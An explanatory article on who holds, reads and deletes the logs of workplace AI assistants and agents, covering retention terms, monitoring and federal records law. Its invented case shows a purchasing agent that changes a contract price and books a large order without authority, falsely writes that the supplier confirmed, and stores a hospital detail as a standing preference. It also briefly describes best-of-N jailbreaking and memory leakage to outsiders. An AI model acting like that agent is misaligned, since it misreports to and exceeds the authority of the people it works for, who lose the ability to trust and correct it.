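# Who controls the logs that AI assistants and agents generate at work

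## What the logs contain and who holds copies of them

An interaction log is a stored record of what passed between a person, an AI system and the tools the system used. Asking a chatbot at work to shorten a report creates one. So does giving a job to an AI agent, a program in which an AI model chooses a series of steps and carries them out through other software, such as reading files, sending email or changing database entries. The chatbot's log may fill a page, while the agent's can be thousands of lines long and include documents that nobody pasted in.

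An AI assistant or agent used at work can involve up to three organisations. The deployer, usually the employer, uses the system. The application vendor sells it. The model provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, runs the underlying model and sometimes sells the system too. Any of them may hold a copy of the log, and outsiders such as regulators, opposing parties in lawsuits and thieves may want it.

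*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) cites a Deloitte report in which 74% of companies expected to make at least moderate use of agents within two years, but only 21% reported having a mature way to govern them. Deloitte considered audit trails of an agent's complete sequence of actions essential to such governance.

### An overnight purchase

In an invented case, Dana buys castings for a pump manufacturer. At 18:42 on a Tuesday, she types a message telling the company's AI purchasing agent that steel has got cheaper, so it should bring the Brightline contract down to the new price and order 4,000 castings. She adds that it shouldn't wait for her, because she will be in hospital for tests on Wednesday. The agent starts work after one in the morning.

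| Time | Tool call | Arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 01:14:08 | `read_file` | Brightline contract | 14 pages; under clause 7 the price follows the steel index "once both parties confirm in writing" |
| 01:14:51 | `get_index` | steel, last 12 months | down 8.0% |
| 01:16:20 | `update_contract` | unit price €37.90 | saved; previous price €41.20 |
| 01:17:02 | `send_email` | to Brightline sales: "Under clause 7 the unit price is now €37.90. Please confirm." | sent |
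| 01:19:40 | `read_inbox` | sender: Brightline | one message: "Thank you. We have received your email." |
| 01:20:13 | `create_order` | 4,000 units at €37.90 | order 8841 booked, €151,600 |
| 01:20:31 | `save_memory` | "Dana in hospital Wednesday. Dana wants Brightline orders booked without waiting." | saved |

The extract leaves out the model's running commentary. Just before the order, at 01:20:05, the model wrote, "Supplier has confirmed. Booking now." Brightline had not confirmed anything, and its reply reads like an automatic receipt.

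### What each kind of log can show

A prompt is whatever goes into the model, and an output is whatever comes back. Dana's prompt was longer than the message she typed, because the software put the company's standing instructions in front of it. The prompt shows what she asked for but not what happened next. The last output of the night might even mislead someone trying to find that out, if it was a summary reporting that Brightline had agreed.

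The trajectory is a better record. It is the ordered sequence of the agent's inputs, outputs, tool calls and tool results during one task, and the table above shows part of one. The table shows that the agent changed the contract at 01:16, before it had written to the supplier. But each result is only what the tool returned. "Sent" means that the company's mail software accepted the message, so the trajectory doesn't show whether anyone at Brightline read it.

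An audit log lists who did what and when, often without the content of the conversation. The log for Copilot, Microsoft's workplace assistant, is typical. It records the time, the user and the application, but not the text of the prompt or response, according to *Collecting Microsoft 365 Copilot Data with Microsoft Purview eDiscovery* (davidrobbins, 2026), a post on the company's security blog. For a related product, Security Copilot, Microsoft separates administrators' actions, metadata about users' activity, and the pairs of prompts and responses. An audit log of Dana's night could well list an order under her account at 01:20, when she was asleep.

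Usage metadata contains even less detail: the model's name and each request's duration, cost, and number of input and output tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure text). It is good for spotting an agent stuck in a loop, but it doesn't show whether a model call led to a good order or a bad one.

Agent memory consists of notes that the system keeps for later sessions. In *FORGETMENOT*, Jarin, Le and Markopoulou (2026) distinguish persistent memory, where the agent stores facts in a dedicated module, from recall of old chats. They divide persistent memory into a visible part, which users can open, and an internal part, which may stay hidden. Memory is poor evidence of what happened because it is often the model's paraphrase. For example, Dana told the agent not to wait on one particular night, but the note saved at 01:20:31 records this as a standing preference. The note also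 adds a medical detail to a purchasing system.

The log may also contain visible reasoning text, such as the line about the supplier having confirmed. This text establishes that the model produced the explanation before acting, but not whether the explanation drove the action. Readers are most likely to read too much into this part of the log because it looks like a motive. When a log has no reasoning text, researchers can try to rebuild it. Wang and colleagues describe a system called Watson that infers candidate reasoning from an agent's inputs and outputs, and they point out that the agent never emitted this reasoning.

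### What logging software captures

Anyone reading a trajectory like Dana's on Wednesday morning can see only what the software recorded overnight. Wang and colleagues reviewed 90 studies of agent logs, published between 2024 and August 2026, and compared logging methods by where they observe the agent, what they keep and how they collect it. Systems commonly keep inputs, results, timings and costs. Fewer record the agent's reasoning or its permissions, meaning what it had authority to do. The extract above has no permission information, so it does not show whether anyone had authorised the agent to change a contract price.

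What a log contains also depends on how it is collected. Most systems build logging into the agent's own software, which ties each action to the step that led to it but works only where someone has installed it. A smaller group records activity from outside the agent, at the gateway between the agent and its tools or in the operating system. An outside monitor on the pump company's order system would record order 8841 even if the agent's own logging had failed, but someone would then have to match the order to Dana's request. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine the two methods. When one agent hands work to another, a log of each agent's activity may not preserve the link between them.

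They insist that later analysis can't faithfully recover evidence that nobody captured during the run. But they recommend that companies work out the smallest set of evidence each purpose needs, rather than log everything, to limit storage and exposure.

Many of these tools take their shared vocabulary from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises the data that software produces about how it runs. Its basic unit is the span, a timed entry for one operation, such as a call to a model. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* lists the fields for a span. The operation's name is required, as is the provider's name for a model call. Token counts and the model's response identifier are recommended. Prompts, outputs, standing instructions, tool arguments and tool results are all "Opt-In". The companion document, *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and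 framework spans*, adds the agent's name, identifier and version and a conversation identifier, and also makes messages opt-in.

So the conventions do not capture content by default. Under the default, the entry for 01:16:20 would show little more than that the agent ran `update_contract` without an error, plus the call's identifier and its duration in milliseconds. It would leave out both prices, the text of the email and the size of the order.

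OpenTelemetry gives its reasons. Content is sensitive and often bulky, storage costs money, regulations may apply, and the people who keep a system running may have no business reading what its users wrote. Developers get three options:

1. Record no content, which is the default.
2. Put the content in the spans themselves, which suits testing environments or storage that already meets privacy rules.
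3. Store the content elsewhere, under its own access controls, and leave only a reference in the span.

The last of these options is recommended for live systems with sensitive data or large volumes. Content uploading works independently of the switches that put content in the spans, so an engineer who sees a trace with no prompts in it can't conclude that nobody kept the prompts.

All this is guidance, not yet a finished standard. The project moved its AI conventions to a separate repository in June 2026. According to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), they still had "Development" status and no official release on 21 August. The defaults above come from the text before the move.

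Commercial products partly follow the same pattern. Last9's *Claude Code* guide shows logging of prompt text and tool inputs turned off for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic says that Cowork, its agent for office work, can export whether the user approved each tool action, rejected it, or had already allowed it to run automatically, and that a shared identifier links everything that followed from one prompt. The extract has no approval field. With one, an investigator could see at once that nobody approved order 8841 at the time.

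### Where the copies come to rest

A monitoring tool that records no content holds only one of several copies of the log, and its default settings don't apply to the others. If the pump company used a fairly ordinary set of products, Dana's task might leave traces in six places.

| Place | What it might hold | What removes it |
|---|---|---|
| Dana's laptop | A transcript, including contract text the agent read | Dana, or an automatic clean-up |
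| Application vendor | The conversation, the task history and the agent's memory | Deletion in the product, separately for each |
| Model provider | The prompt and output of every model call | The provider's own schedule |
| Monitoring tool | Timings, tool names and costs; content if someone switched it on | The settings of that tool |
| Company archive | A compliance copy of prompts and responses | The employer's retention policy |
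| Systems the agent acted on | The new price, order 8841, the sent email and Brightline's copy of it | Each system's own administrator |

People tend to forget the copy on the user's laptop. Claude Code writes its transcripts to the user's disk as plain text, and Anthropic warns that these include anything that passes through a tool, such as file contents, command output and pasted text. The program deletes them after 30 days by default. Anthropic also has a standard 30-day retention period for the business customer data it holds on its own systems, which runs separately. Some providers offer zero data retention, which means they do not store prompts and outputs after processing, with exceptions that vary. That would remove the copies in the third row of the table but not those in the other five.

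The monitoring copy is sent separately from the other copies. Anthropic's *Monitoring* page describes how an employer can export Cowork's events. With Claude Code, Anthropic separates the stream that goes to the customer's chosen system from the operational telemetry that goes to Anthropic.

Microsoft stores the records of its AI assistants in several places. Copilot's prompts and responses go into a hidden folder in the user's mailbox. Its memories are stored as contact cards in another hidden folder of the same mailbox. Pages that a user creates with Copilot are files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, and davidrobbins warns that a mailbox search misses them. When Microsoft's meeting assistant takes part in a Teams chat, a copy of the exchange is saved in a hidden folder for every attendee.

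Deletion removes only one of these copies at a time. Suppose the pump company's agent ran on Copilot, the employer's policy was to delete messages after 30 days, and Dana deleted her chat on day 10. She would no longer see it, but according to Microsoft, the messages would move to another hidden folder, where compliance staff could still search for them. Permanent deletion would typically come within about a week of day 30. Even when the policy is to delete messages after one day, deletion can take 16 days. A legal hold, an instruction to stop deleting possible evidence, suspends permanent deletion until the hold ends. Microsoft tells customers that what appears in the app is "not an accurate reflection" of what the archive retains.

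Deleting a Copilot conversation doesn't delete the memory derived from it, so the note about Dana's hospital visit would remain after she deleted the chat. But retention policies and holds don't currently cover memories. Dana could therefore erase the note, and her employer couldn't easily prevent it, even while a hold preserved a copy of the chat that she couldn't remove.

*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes a similar split in ChatGPT, where memories, chat history, files and connected apps are each deleted separately.

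Memory also creates further copies. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes the usual cycle. The software retrieves old memories, shows them to the model with the new messages, and stores what the model writes, so later memories derive from earlier ones. In one test run, 2,795 turns of conversation produced 967 derived memories. Deleting the original message does not delete the memories derived from it. Deleted text can also remain in unused parts of the database, in search indexes and in backups, and one version of the memory software mem0 copies the text of a deleted memory into a history table.

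*AfterDeleteBench* (Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect by giving an agent an invented secret, building a summary of its records, deleting the original record and then asking for the secret. A small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, produced the secret in about two thirds of cases, while matching agents that had never received it never did. The summary was a word-for-word copy of the records, so the test shows that a deleted secret can survive in a summary, but the figure is not an estimate of how often this happens in commercial products. Three models also rebuilt the secret in 62 to 99% of cases when only its parts remained, in separate entries with a public rule for joining them. Deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the original record reduced recovery to zero in the settings tested, but this requires a complete list of which summary came from which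 record.

For commercial products, the best evidence comes from Jarin and colleagues, who ran about 3,800 conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika in June and July 2026. They played two invented people with unusual personal details, so that a correct answer could only have come from memory. The memories that users could view contained around 20% fewer of these details than the agents turned out to have. Full deletion cut the leakage substantially, but all five products still disclosed some information afterwards. The study used only two personas, and the researchers had to infer what was stored from what the agents said. I would therefore not rely on the exact percentages, but the finding that all five products leaked information after deletion is hard to dismiss.

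In a separate demonstration, Gemini had access to email and passed stored details to an outside recipient at a rate of 31.9%. Details of Dana's hospital visit could reach Brightline's inbox the same way, and neither she nor her employer could delete them there.

### Four senses of control

With so many copies about, "who controls the log?" has no single answer, partly because the word covers four different things.

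Owning a log means having the legal rights in it, but not necessarily control over every copy. A contract may make the pump company the owner of every word Dana exchanged with the agent, but the company would still need the model provider's cooperation to see or erase the provider's copy.

Compliance administrators can search Microsoft's hidden mailbox folder with special tools, but Microsoft did not design it for users or ordinary administrators to open. Dana can therefore lose access to her own conversation while a compliance administrator can still retrieve it.

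Permission to delete a log is separate from permission to read it. Dana can clear her chat window, but her employer's policy sets when the archived copy is deleted, and a hold overrides that policy. Someone on the monitoring team might be allowed to delete a trace but not to read the prompts in it.

The last sense is being answerable, which means having to explain what the log shows and take the consequences. Scholars define this kind of accountability in many ways. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) cites a review of 217 articles on the accountability of non-governmental organisations that found 113 distinct conceptions of it. The common core, in Cranefield and Oren's survey, is a relationship between someone who gives an account and someone entitled to demand one. The first party supplies information, then the two argue over it, and finally the second party reaches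 a judgment and may impose a sanction.

On Wednesday Dana's manager will want an account from Dana, and Brightline will want one from the company. Dana will struggle to give hers if she can't open the trajectory. Cranefield and Oren would like software agents to be able to give accounts themselves, but if Dana asks this one why it placed the order, it will generate a new answer that is only as good as whatever log it can consult. They also observe that anyone who expects to answer for their actions may have to decide in advance what information to keep. At the pump company, whoever configured the logging probably made that decision months before Dana typed anything.

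## How contracts and settings divide control of the logs

Someone at the pump company also chose what kind of account its buyers would use, and that choice largely determines who can read, keep or erase the logs. AI companies offer three main kinds. A personal account is a contract between one user and the vendor. A company workspace, such as ChatGPT Enterprise, puts an employer's users under one contract and gives the employer's administrators tools to manage them. An API lets a customer's own software send prompts to a model and receive outputs without a chat window. Developers who build agents like Dana's generally use an API.

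### What each kind of account provides

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) govern personal accounts, and separate business terms govern the other two. These terms and OpenAI's help pages divide control as follows.

| | Personal ChatGPT account | ChatGPT Enterprise | API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns inputs and outputs | The user | The company | The API customer |
| How long OpenAI stores them | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | The same, unless the company sets a period of at least 90 days | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring; some features store data until the customer deletes it |
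| Who can read or export them | The user | The user and the company's administrators | The customer, for data it chose to store |
| Who can delete them | The user | The user and the company's administrators | The customer, except for the monitoring logs, which expire on OpenAI's schedule |

In all three columns, OpenAI can keep data longer for legal or security reasons. OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* adds an exception for chats that the company has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account.

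Ownership is the least useful of the four rows. OpenAI's contracts promise business customers that they own their inputs and outputs, but only "as between" the customer and OpenAI. This means that OpenAI doesn't claim the text, but it doesn't settle whether the pump company or Brightline owns the wording of a contract that Dana pasted in. Under OpenAI's *Service terms*, material that ChatGPT fetches from a connected app belongs to neither the customer nor OpenAI, and the app's own terms may apply to it.

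Storage periods vary between vendors. Users of personal Claude accounts can delete a chat at any time, and Anthropic then removes it from its systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. Microsoft keeps consumer Copilot conversations for 18 months by default. Anthropic's standard period for API customers is 30 days, with exceptions for legal duties, enforcement of its usage policy and services where the customer controls the period, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

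Claude Enterprise, Anthropic's company workspace, keeps chats indefinitely unless an owner of the account sets a limit. The shortest limit is 30 days from the last activity, according to Anthropic's *Configure custom data retention controls for Enterprise plans*. A company could not use the retention settings of either Claude Enterprise or ChatGPT Enterprise to delete its buyers' chats within a week. Copilot's one-day setting comes closer, but the actual deletion happens later than the setting suggests.

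Employers only recently gained the power to read chats on at least one of OpenAI's business plans. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, recorded new wording on OpenAI's enterprise privacy page on 28 May 2026. Under the old wording, only users could view their own conversations, and each user controlled whether to keep them. Under the new wording, administrators can view, export and delete users' conversations and decide how long the workspace keeps its data.

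ConductAtlas does not identify which plan changed. OpenAI's *Service terms*, which it updated on 13 November, give only administrators of ChatGPT Enterprise and its education and healthcare versions access to content. The terms let administrators of the separate Business plan control who uses the workspace, but don't mention reading chats. A company on the Business plan should therefore check with OpenAI before telling staff whether their chats are private.

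### How zero data retention works

Zero data retention is narrower than its name suggests. OpenAI gives a detailed account of it in its documentation for developers.

A request to OpenAI's API can leave two kinds of stored data. OpenAI normally keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days in abuse monitoring logs, which help it enforce its rules. Some features also store "application state", the data they need to continue later, such as an uploaded file or the earlier turns of a conversation.

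With zero data retention, a request goes through these steps:

1. The customer applies, accepts extra requirements and gets OpenAI's approval. Its administrator then turns the arrangement on for the whole organisation or for one project.
2. The customer's software sends a prompt. Even if the software asks OpenAI to store the response, OpenAI treats the `store` setting as false.
3. The model generates an output, and automated safety systems check that single exchange.
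4. OpenAI returns the output and leaves the content of the exchange out of its abuse monitoring logs.

A weaker option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, also keeps content out of those logs but still lets features store application state.

Zero data retention has several exceptions:

- **Features with saved state.** Uploaded files, stored conversations, batch jobs, fine-tuning and OpenAI's agents endpoint can all store data even when the customer has zero data retention. (An endpoint is the address to which software sends one type of request.)
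- **Short-lived copies.** OpenAI holds responses for about ten minutes when a task runs in the background, and audio outputs for an hour. Encrypted caches can stay on its machines for up to 24 hours.
- **Suspected child abuse images.** OpenAI keeps images that its classifier flags, so that staff can review them. US law requires it to report such material.
- **Outside tools.** If the model calls a tool that another company runs, that company's retention policy applies to whatever it receives.
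- **Usage data.** OpenAI still collects billing information and usage statistics, which don't contain the customer's content.

Saved state is the exception that matters most for agents, because an agent needs a history of what it has done so far. The developer of Dana's agent could keep that history on its own servers and send the relevant parts with each call to an eligible endpoint. OpenAI would then store none of it beyond the short-lived copies. If the developer used the agents endpoint instead, OpenAI would store the history until someone deleted it. Dana would see no difference, and the account could have zero data retention turned on in both cases.

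Anthropic also offers zero data retention by agreement, again with some products excluded. It is available for API workspaces, for Claude Code on the Enterprise plan and through the large cloud platforms. Chat and Cowork on Claude Enterprise have standard retention, according to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. A zero-retention agreement can therefore cover a company's programmers while Anthropic stores what the purchasing department types into Chat or Cowork.

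In an older version of its documentation, Microsoft said it monitored its workplace Copilot for abuse in real time, without standing access to customers' data. Microsoft had opted Copilot out of the human review available in Azure OpenAI, its service for developers.

### Extra conditions on the strongest models

Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required at least 30 days' data retention for its strongest models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists them, up to Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November. The rule applies wherever customers use these models, including through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays in Amazon's or Google's cloud.

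Anthropic retains the conversations because some attacks show up only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. By default, no Anthropic employee can read the conversations. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers can open it, and Anthropic records each access in a log that the reviewers cannot change.

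Most business customers noticed no change, because Anthropic already stored their data. Customers with zero data retention had to turn storage on before they could use the new models, although they could do this for just one workspace. Many declined, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models on private questions and did not want to hand over those questions, was one of them. The article adds that Anthropic can keep flagged content for up to two years.

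Anthropic later announced a compromise. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system in which the customer can store the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and sends any warnings to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic charges nothing for this, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

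The system was due to roll out in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, Anthropic is letting eligible customers use the Fable models with zero data retention for their own internal applications. Anthropic can change or withdraw this permission.

OpenAI presented itself as the alternative to Anthropic on 19 August, when it announced that it would keep offering zero data retention for its best models. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies the same day. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system called Private Safety Processing, which also looks for patterns across stored requests. Either the customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys that the customer controls. OpenAI receives only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

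Anthropic and OpenAI differ less than their announcements suggest. In its developer documentation, OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for a particular customer, after giving that customer written notice. It can then apply one of two regimes. Under the first, it keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages, and nobody reads them unless the law requires it. Under the second, which it can use where reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks, it may keep content that its classifiers flag and have staff read it. Customers can see Anthropic's condition in advance because it comes with the model, whereas OpenAI's depends on a later decision about the customer.

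DeepLearning.AI's article objects to both designs because a promise that employees can't see the data doesn't cover the company's systems, which have to decrypt the text to scan it. When the article appeared, neither company had explained how this would work or published an independent audit, though OpenAI's documentation now refers customers to a technical white paper. The objection holds however good the engineering is. Storing the log on the customer's servers limits which people can open it, but the provider's software still has to process its contents.

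### What administrators can see

At companies that use Microsoft's products, administrators view Copilot records through Purview, a set of compliance tools. Its audit log, which Microsoft keeps for 180 days by default, lists Copilot interactions and can include the files that Copilot opened and their sensitivity labels. Staff with the right permissions can read the text of conversations through eDiscovery, a search tool for investigations and lawsuits. A screen called activity explorer can also display prompts and responses.

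The search settings affect what an investigator finds. Suppose Dana's agent ran on Copilot and someone searched her mailbox for order number 8841. By default, a keyword search returns only messages containing the keyword, as davidrobbins explains. It might find the agent's closing summary, but it would miss the message Dana typed at 18:42, before the order existed. A premium option adds the rest of the conversation from the 12 hours before and after each match, which would include her message with about five hours to spare. If she had typed it on Tuesday morning, even this option would have missed it, and the investigator would have seen the order without the instruction that led to it.

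ChatGPT Enterprise sends its logs to the customer's own security software. A December 2025 update to OpenAI's *New compliance and administrative tools for ChatGPT Enterprise* (2024) describes the logs as a series of unalterable files, each covering a set period. They record close to a full trajectory, judging by a list from Enkrypt AI, a security company whose product reads them. The list includes chats, the tool calls of Codex (OpenAI's coding agent), the messages from custom agents' runs, and the queries that ChatGPT sends to connected apps, along with the results.

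According to Cyberhaven's *ChatGPT Enterprise Deployment Documentation*, an employer can still use compliance software to retrieve a chat for up to 30 days after the user deletes it. Once a user deletes a file saved to ChatGPT's library, however, the software can no longer retrieve it, although OpenAI may keep it in backups for another 30 days. An administrator might therefore be able to read a deleted chat about a contract but not open the deleted contract file.

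When someone leaves and the company deletes their account, Microsoft keeps any Copilot messages that are under a retention policy in an inactive mailbox, where investigators can still search them. For ChatGPT, the outcome depends on the plan, the feature and the workspace's retention policy, according to OpenAI's *Data retention when a member is removed from a workspace*. Either way, the person who left loses access immediately.

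Eligible Anthropic customers can add "access transparency" logs, which record when Anthropic staff open the customers' retained data. They can also manage the encryption keys themselves.

### Agents that the standard logs miss

The logs of a company workspace cover only what happens in that workspace. Enkrypt AI warns that the ChatGPT Enterprise compliance logs don't include the activity of agents built on OpenAI's API. If the pump company's developers built such an agent, they would have to build or buy logging for it, even though the company pays OpenAI for both ChatGPT Enterprise and the API.

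Microsoft's coverage is wider, but some of it depends on settings and billing. In general, Microsoft gives an agent the same protections as the app it belongs to. For agents built in Copilot Studio, the audit log contains only an identifier for the transcript, and Microsoft saves the text separately. If the company publishes such an agent on a channel outside Microsoft's products, Microsoft requires pay-as-you-go billing before Purview can manage the agent's interactions.

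Purview can also retain prompts and responses from other companies' products, including ChatGPT, Google Gemini and DeepSeek, once an administrator creates a collection policy that captures them. The audit log for these products costs extra, and Microsoft keeps it for 180 days. If an organization has not approved the charge, an agent may leave no log in Purview.

### Dana uses the company account

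Suppose Dana gives her instructions through ChatGPT Enterprise. OpenAI treats the pump company as the owner of the conversation. Dana and the company's administrators can each read or delete it. If Dana deletes it, the administrators have up to 30 days to retrieve a copy. The company decides how long the workspace keeps chats that nobody deletes. OpenAI can keep deleted chats longer for security or legal reasons.

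OpenAI's *Service terms* make the customer responsible for the agent's actions and any purchases it makes, and require the customer to provide oversight that suits the task. The customer must also get any consent it needs from staff before its administrators read their chats. So if Brightline disputes order 8841, the pump company has to deal with the dispute, and it has the tools to read the log.

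### Dana uses a personal account

Suppose Dana finds the company's tool slow and pastes the Brightline contract into her own ChatGPT account. Under OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (there is a separate version for the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK), Dana owns the conversation as between her and OpenAI. She can read and delete it, and OpenAI may use it to train models unless she opts out. Her employer can't search the account, set a retention period for it or tell from its own ChatGPT logs that the conversation took place.

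One of two ways the employer may still get a copy is through a collection policy in Purview that captures ChatGPT content. If the employer has set one up, Microsoft stores the captured prompts and responses in a hidden folder of Dana's work mailbox. That copy remains even if Dana deletes the chat from ChatGPT.

The other way applies if Dana registered with her work email address. OpenAI may then move her account into her employer's business account. OpenAI notifies her first, unless her employer has already warned staff that it may monitor and control such accounts. After the move, an administrator can read the account's content and lock her out. The clause makes no exception for older chats, so the administrator could read conversations that were private when Dana wrote them.

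Dana also takes on more risk here than on the company account. By accepting the terms, she promises OpenAI that she has all the rights she needs to provide the input, but she may not have the right to share Brightline's contract. If someone later asks what she shared, only she and OpenAI may have the log.

### A third company supplies the agent

In the last case, the pump company buys its purchasing agent from a software vendor that built it on OpenAI's API. The vendor is now OpenAI's customer, so OpenAI's terms give it ownership of the inputs and outputs as between the two of them. Any rights the pump company has must come from its own contract with the vendor.

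The vendor can read whatever its software stores, and OpenAI holds its own abuse monitoring logs. The pump company sees what the vendor's product displays or exports, and it has to ask the vendor to erase the rest. The vendor can delete its own copies and any application state, but it must wait for OpenAI's monitoring logs to expire.

Zero data retention also depends on the vendor. OpenAI approves it for a specific customer's organisation or project, so the pump company's approval wouldn't cover the vendor's calls. With Anthropic's strongest models, some products built on Claude can pass the temporary zero-retention option on to their eligible business customers, under terms the vendor agrees with Anthropic. Without such terms, a vendor that moved its agent from an older Claude model to Fable 5.2 would have to turn on 30-day retention. The pump company might not learn of the change unless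 its contract required the vendor to give notice.

Being answerable is the only kind of control that stays mostly with the pump company. Brightline's contract is with the pump company, so the pump company must explain why its agent changed the price before the supplier had agreed. The vendor has the trajectory that would help explain this. Unless the pump company negotiated a right to that trajectory when it bought the agent, it will have to rely on the vendor's goodwill when the vendor may be worried about being blamed.

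## When the law requires an organisation to keep its AI logs

The pump company would be in a stronger position if a law required someone to keep the trajectory of Dana's order. Neither the US nor the EU has a general law that requires keeping AI logs, so whether a duty exists depends on who uses the AI system and for what.

Lawmakers have tried two approaches. The first treats a log as a record if people relied on it or shared it. A record is information that the organisation keeps for a set period as evidence of its business. US federal agencies work under a test of this kind. The second approach requires certain AI systems to generate logs and certain companies to store them, even if nobody opens them. The EU does this for systems it classes as high-risk.

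Outside regulated fields, a private company mostly decides for itself which AI content is a record. The law firm Reed Smith recommends asking whether anyone relied on the output to make a decision or included it in finished work. Drafts and summaries made for convenience can be deleted sooner. Reed Smith also advises companies to have staff save finished work in the company's own record system, because an AI tool generally shouldn't serve as one.

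On this advice, the pump company would keep the amended Brightline contract and order 8841, as it would if Dana had typed them. The trajectory is harder to classify. No person relied on it that night, because no one was awake, but the agent based its purchase entirely on it.

### The National Archives test

The National Archives, which oversees record-keeping across the US government, sent agencies its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* on 21 August 2026. The government had over 3.4 million AI users by May, according to an official quoted in FedScoop's *Agencies can use some AI without creating records, memo says*.

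Under the guidance, using an AI platform does not in itself create a federal record. The Federal Records Act requires information to meet two conditions to count as a record. First, an agency must have made or received it in the course of public business. Second, the agency must have preserved it, or it must be "appropriate for preservation", as evidence of what the government did or because its information is valuable.

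The National Archives explains how each term applies to AI:

- **Made** covers anything that employees or contractors create in the course of their official duties.
- **Received** covers anything that staff accept or collect in the course of those duties.
- **Preserved** means filed or stored systematically. For example, an agency might require staff who handle freedom-of-information requests to save the prompts they used to search for documents, in case they later have to explain the search to a court.
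- **Appropriate for preservation** means that the agency ought to keep the information, even if none of its existing policies mention it.

The meaning of "received" matters most for chatbots. If an official asks ChatGPT or Claude a question and leaves the answer on the vendor's platform, the agency has not necessarily received it. That changes if someone downloads the answer, or otherwise captures it in an agency system, and uses it for official purposes.

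Enid Zhou, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), had raised a related problem two years earlier. In comments reproduced in EPIC's *FedScoop* (2024), Zhou pointed out that a contract clause between OpenAI and the Department of Homeland Security left it unclear whether prompts and outputs were agency records, and wondered whether an agency could search them in a company's storage. The guidance partly addresses this by treating some of the material stored there as outside the agency's records.

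Agencies then consider six factors listed by the National Archives: whether the agency used the information in official business, relied on it in a decision, circulated it, integrated it into its systems, controlled it, or has to keep it for some other business or legal reason. The National Archives does not weight the factors or say how many must apply. Each agency has the main responsibility for deciding what is a record.

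Two scenarios illustrate the factors. In one, an employee asks an AI platform some early questions for a white paper, with its history feature on in case she wants to look back. Her assignment then changes, and she never uses the answers, shares them or saves them to an agency system, so they are probably not records.

In the other example, an agency keeps an audit trail of everything its employees do on its AI platform. The security department suspects an employee of misusing resources, so it captures that person's audit trail for a certain period and uses it in an investigation. The agency's filing rules require such reports to go into the case file. The captured trail is now a federal record, although the same entries could have been in the AI system for months without being one.

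Once something is a record, an agency can delete it only under a schedule that the National Archives has approved. Two categories allow early deletion:

- A **transitory** record is one that the agency needs for less than 180 days and doesn't need for financial or legal obligations. The agency can destroy it when it has no further use for it.
- An **intermediary** record is one that someone uses to create a later record. The agency can destroy it once the later record exists.

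Anything else follows the schedule for the finished product. An email that an official writes with AI follows the rules for emails, and a final report follows the rules for reports. The National Archives describes the use of AI as "secondary".

### A purchasing agent at a federal agency

If Dana bought castings for a federal agency that runs pumping stations, and the same agent did the same things overnight, the law would probably treat the parts of the log differently.

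| Part of the log | Likely status under the guidance |
|---|---|
| Dana's instruction at 18:42 | A record if the agency has captured it in its own system; uncertain if it exists only on the vendor's platform |
| The new contract price and order 8841 | Records, under the schedule for purchasing |
| The email to Brightline and the reply | Records, under the schedule for emails |
| "Supplier has confirmed. Booking now." | Uncertain until someone captures it, for example for an investigation |
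| The note about Dana's hospital visit | Probably not a record while nobody acts on it, but less clearly so once the agent uses it to book another order |

The line about the supplier's confirmation would be the most useful in a dispute, but it is among the least certain to survive. If the vendor deleted its logs after 30 days and Brightline complained in the sixth week, the agency would have no logs left to capture.

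A records officer could argue that the whole trajectory was a record from the start, because the agency used it in official business, an order of this size creates financial obligations, and agencies' policies must protect the government's legal and financial rights. But the guidance doesn't address the point directly. The National Archives describes five common uses of AI: answering research questions, summarising documents, drafting, writing up meetings and revising text. In all five, a person receives text and decides what to do with it. An agent that places an order has already acted, and the trajectory may be the only account of why. The National Archives has left room for more guidance as new uses emerge.

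### Whether agencies can avoid scrutiny

Ramzanali and Mullins (2026), in *Federal Employees' AI Prompts Are Records … in Narrow Circumstances*, object that agencies can effectively shield their decisions from oversight by failing to create records of their AI interactions. Marcum (2026) took up the point two days later and read the guidance to mean that prompts are records only if agencies maintain them on their own systems. He also complained that there seemed to have been no chance to comment on the policy.

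Much of the guidance supports the objection. Some AI products let officials switch off the history feature, which leaves less to find. If an official leaves a chat on the vendor's platform, the agency may have nothing to keep. The agency that would face the scrutiny also decides what counts as a record. The act's enforcement provisions offer little help because they don't apply to a chat that was never a record. If someone unlawfully removes records, the head of the agency must seek their recovery through the Attorney General. If the agency head fails to act, the Archivist must make the request and tell Congress.

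Other parts of the guidance limit the problem. The act requires agencies to make, as well as preserve, records that adequately document their decisions and essential transactions. The National Archives reminds agencies that their policies must allow proper scrutiny by Congress and ensure that substantive decisions reached electronically are documented. An official who rejects a grant application on a chatbot's advice must therefore still document the rejection.

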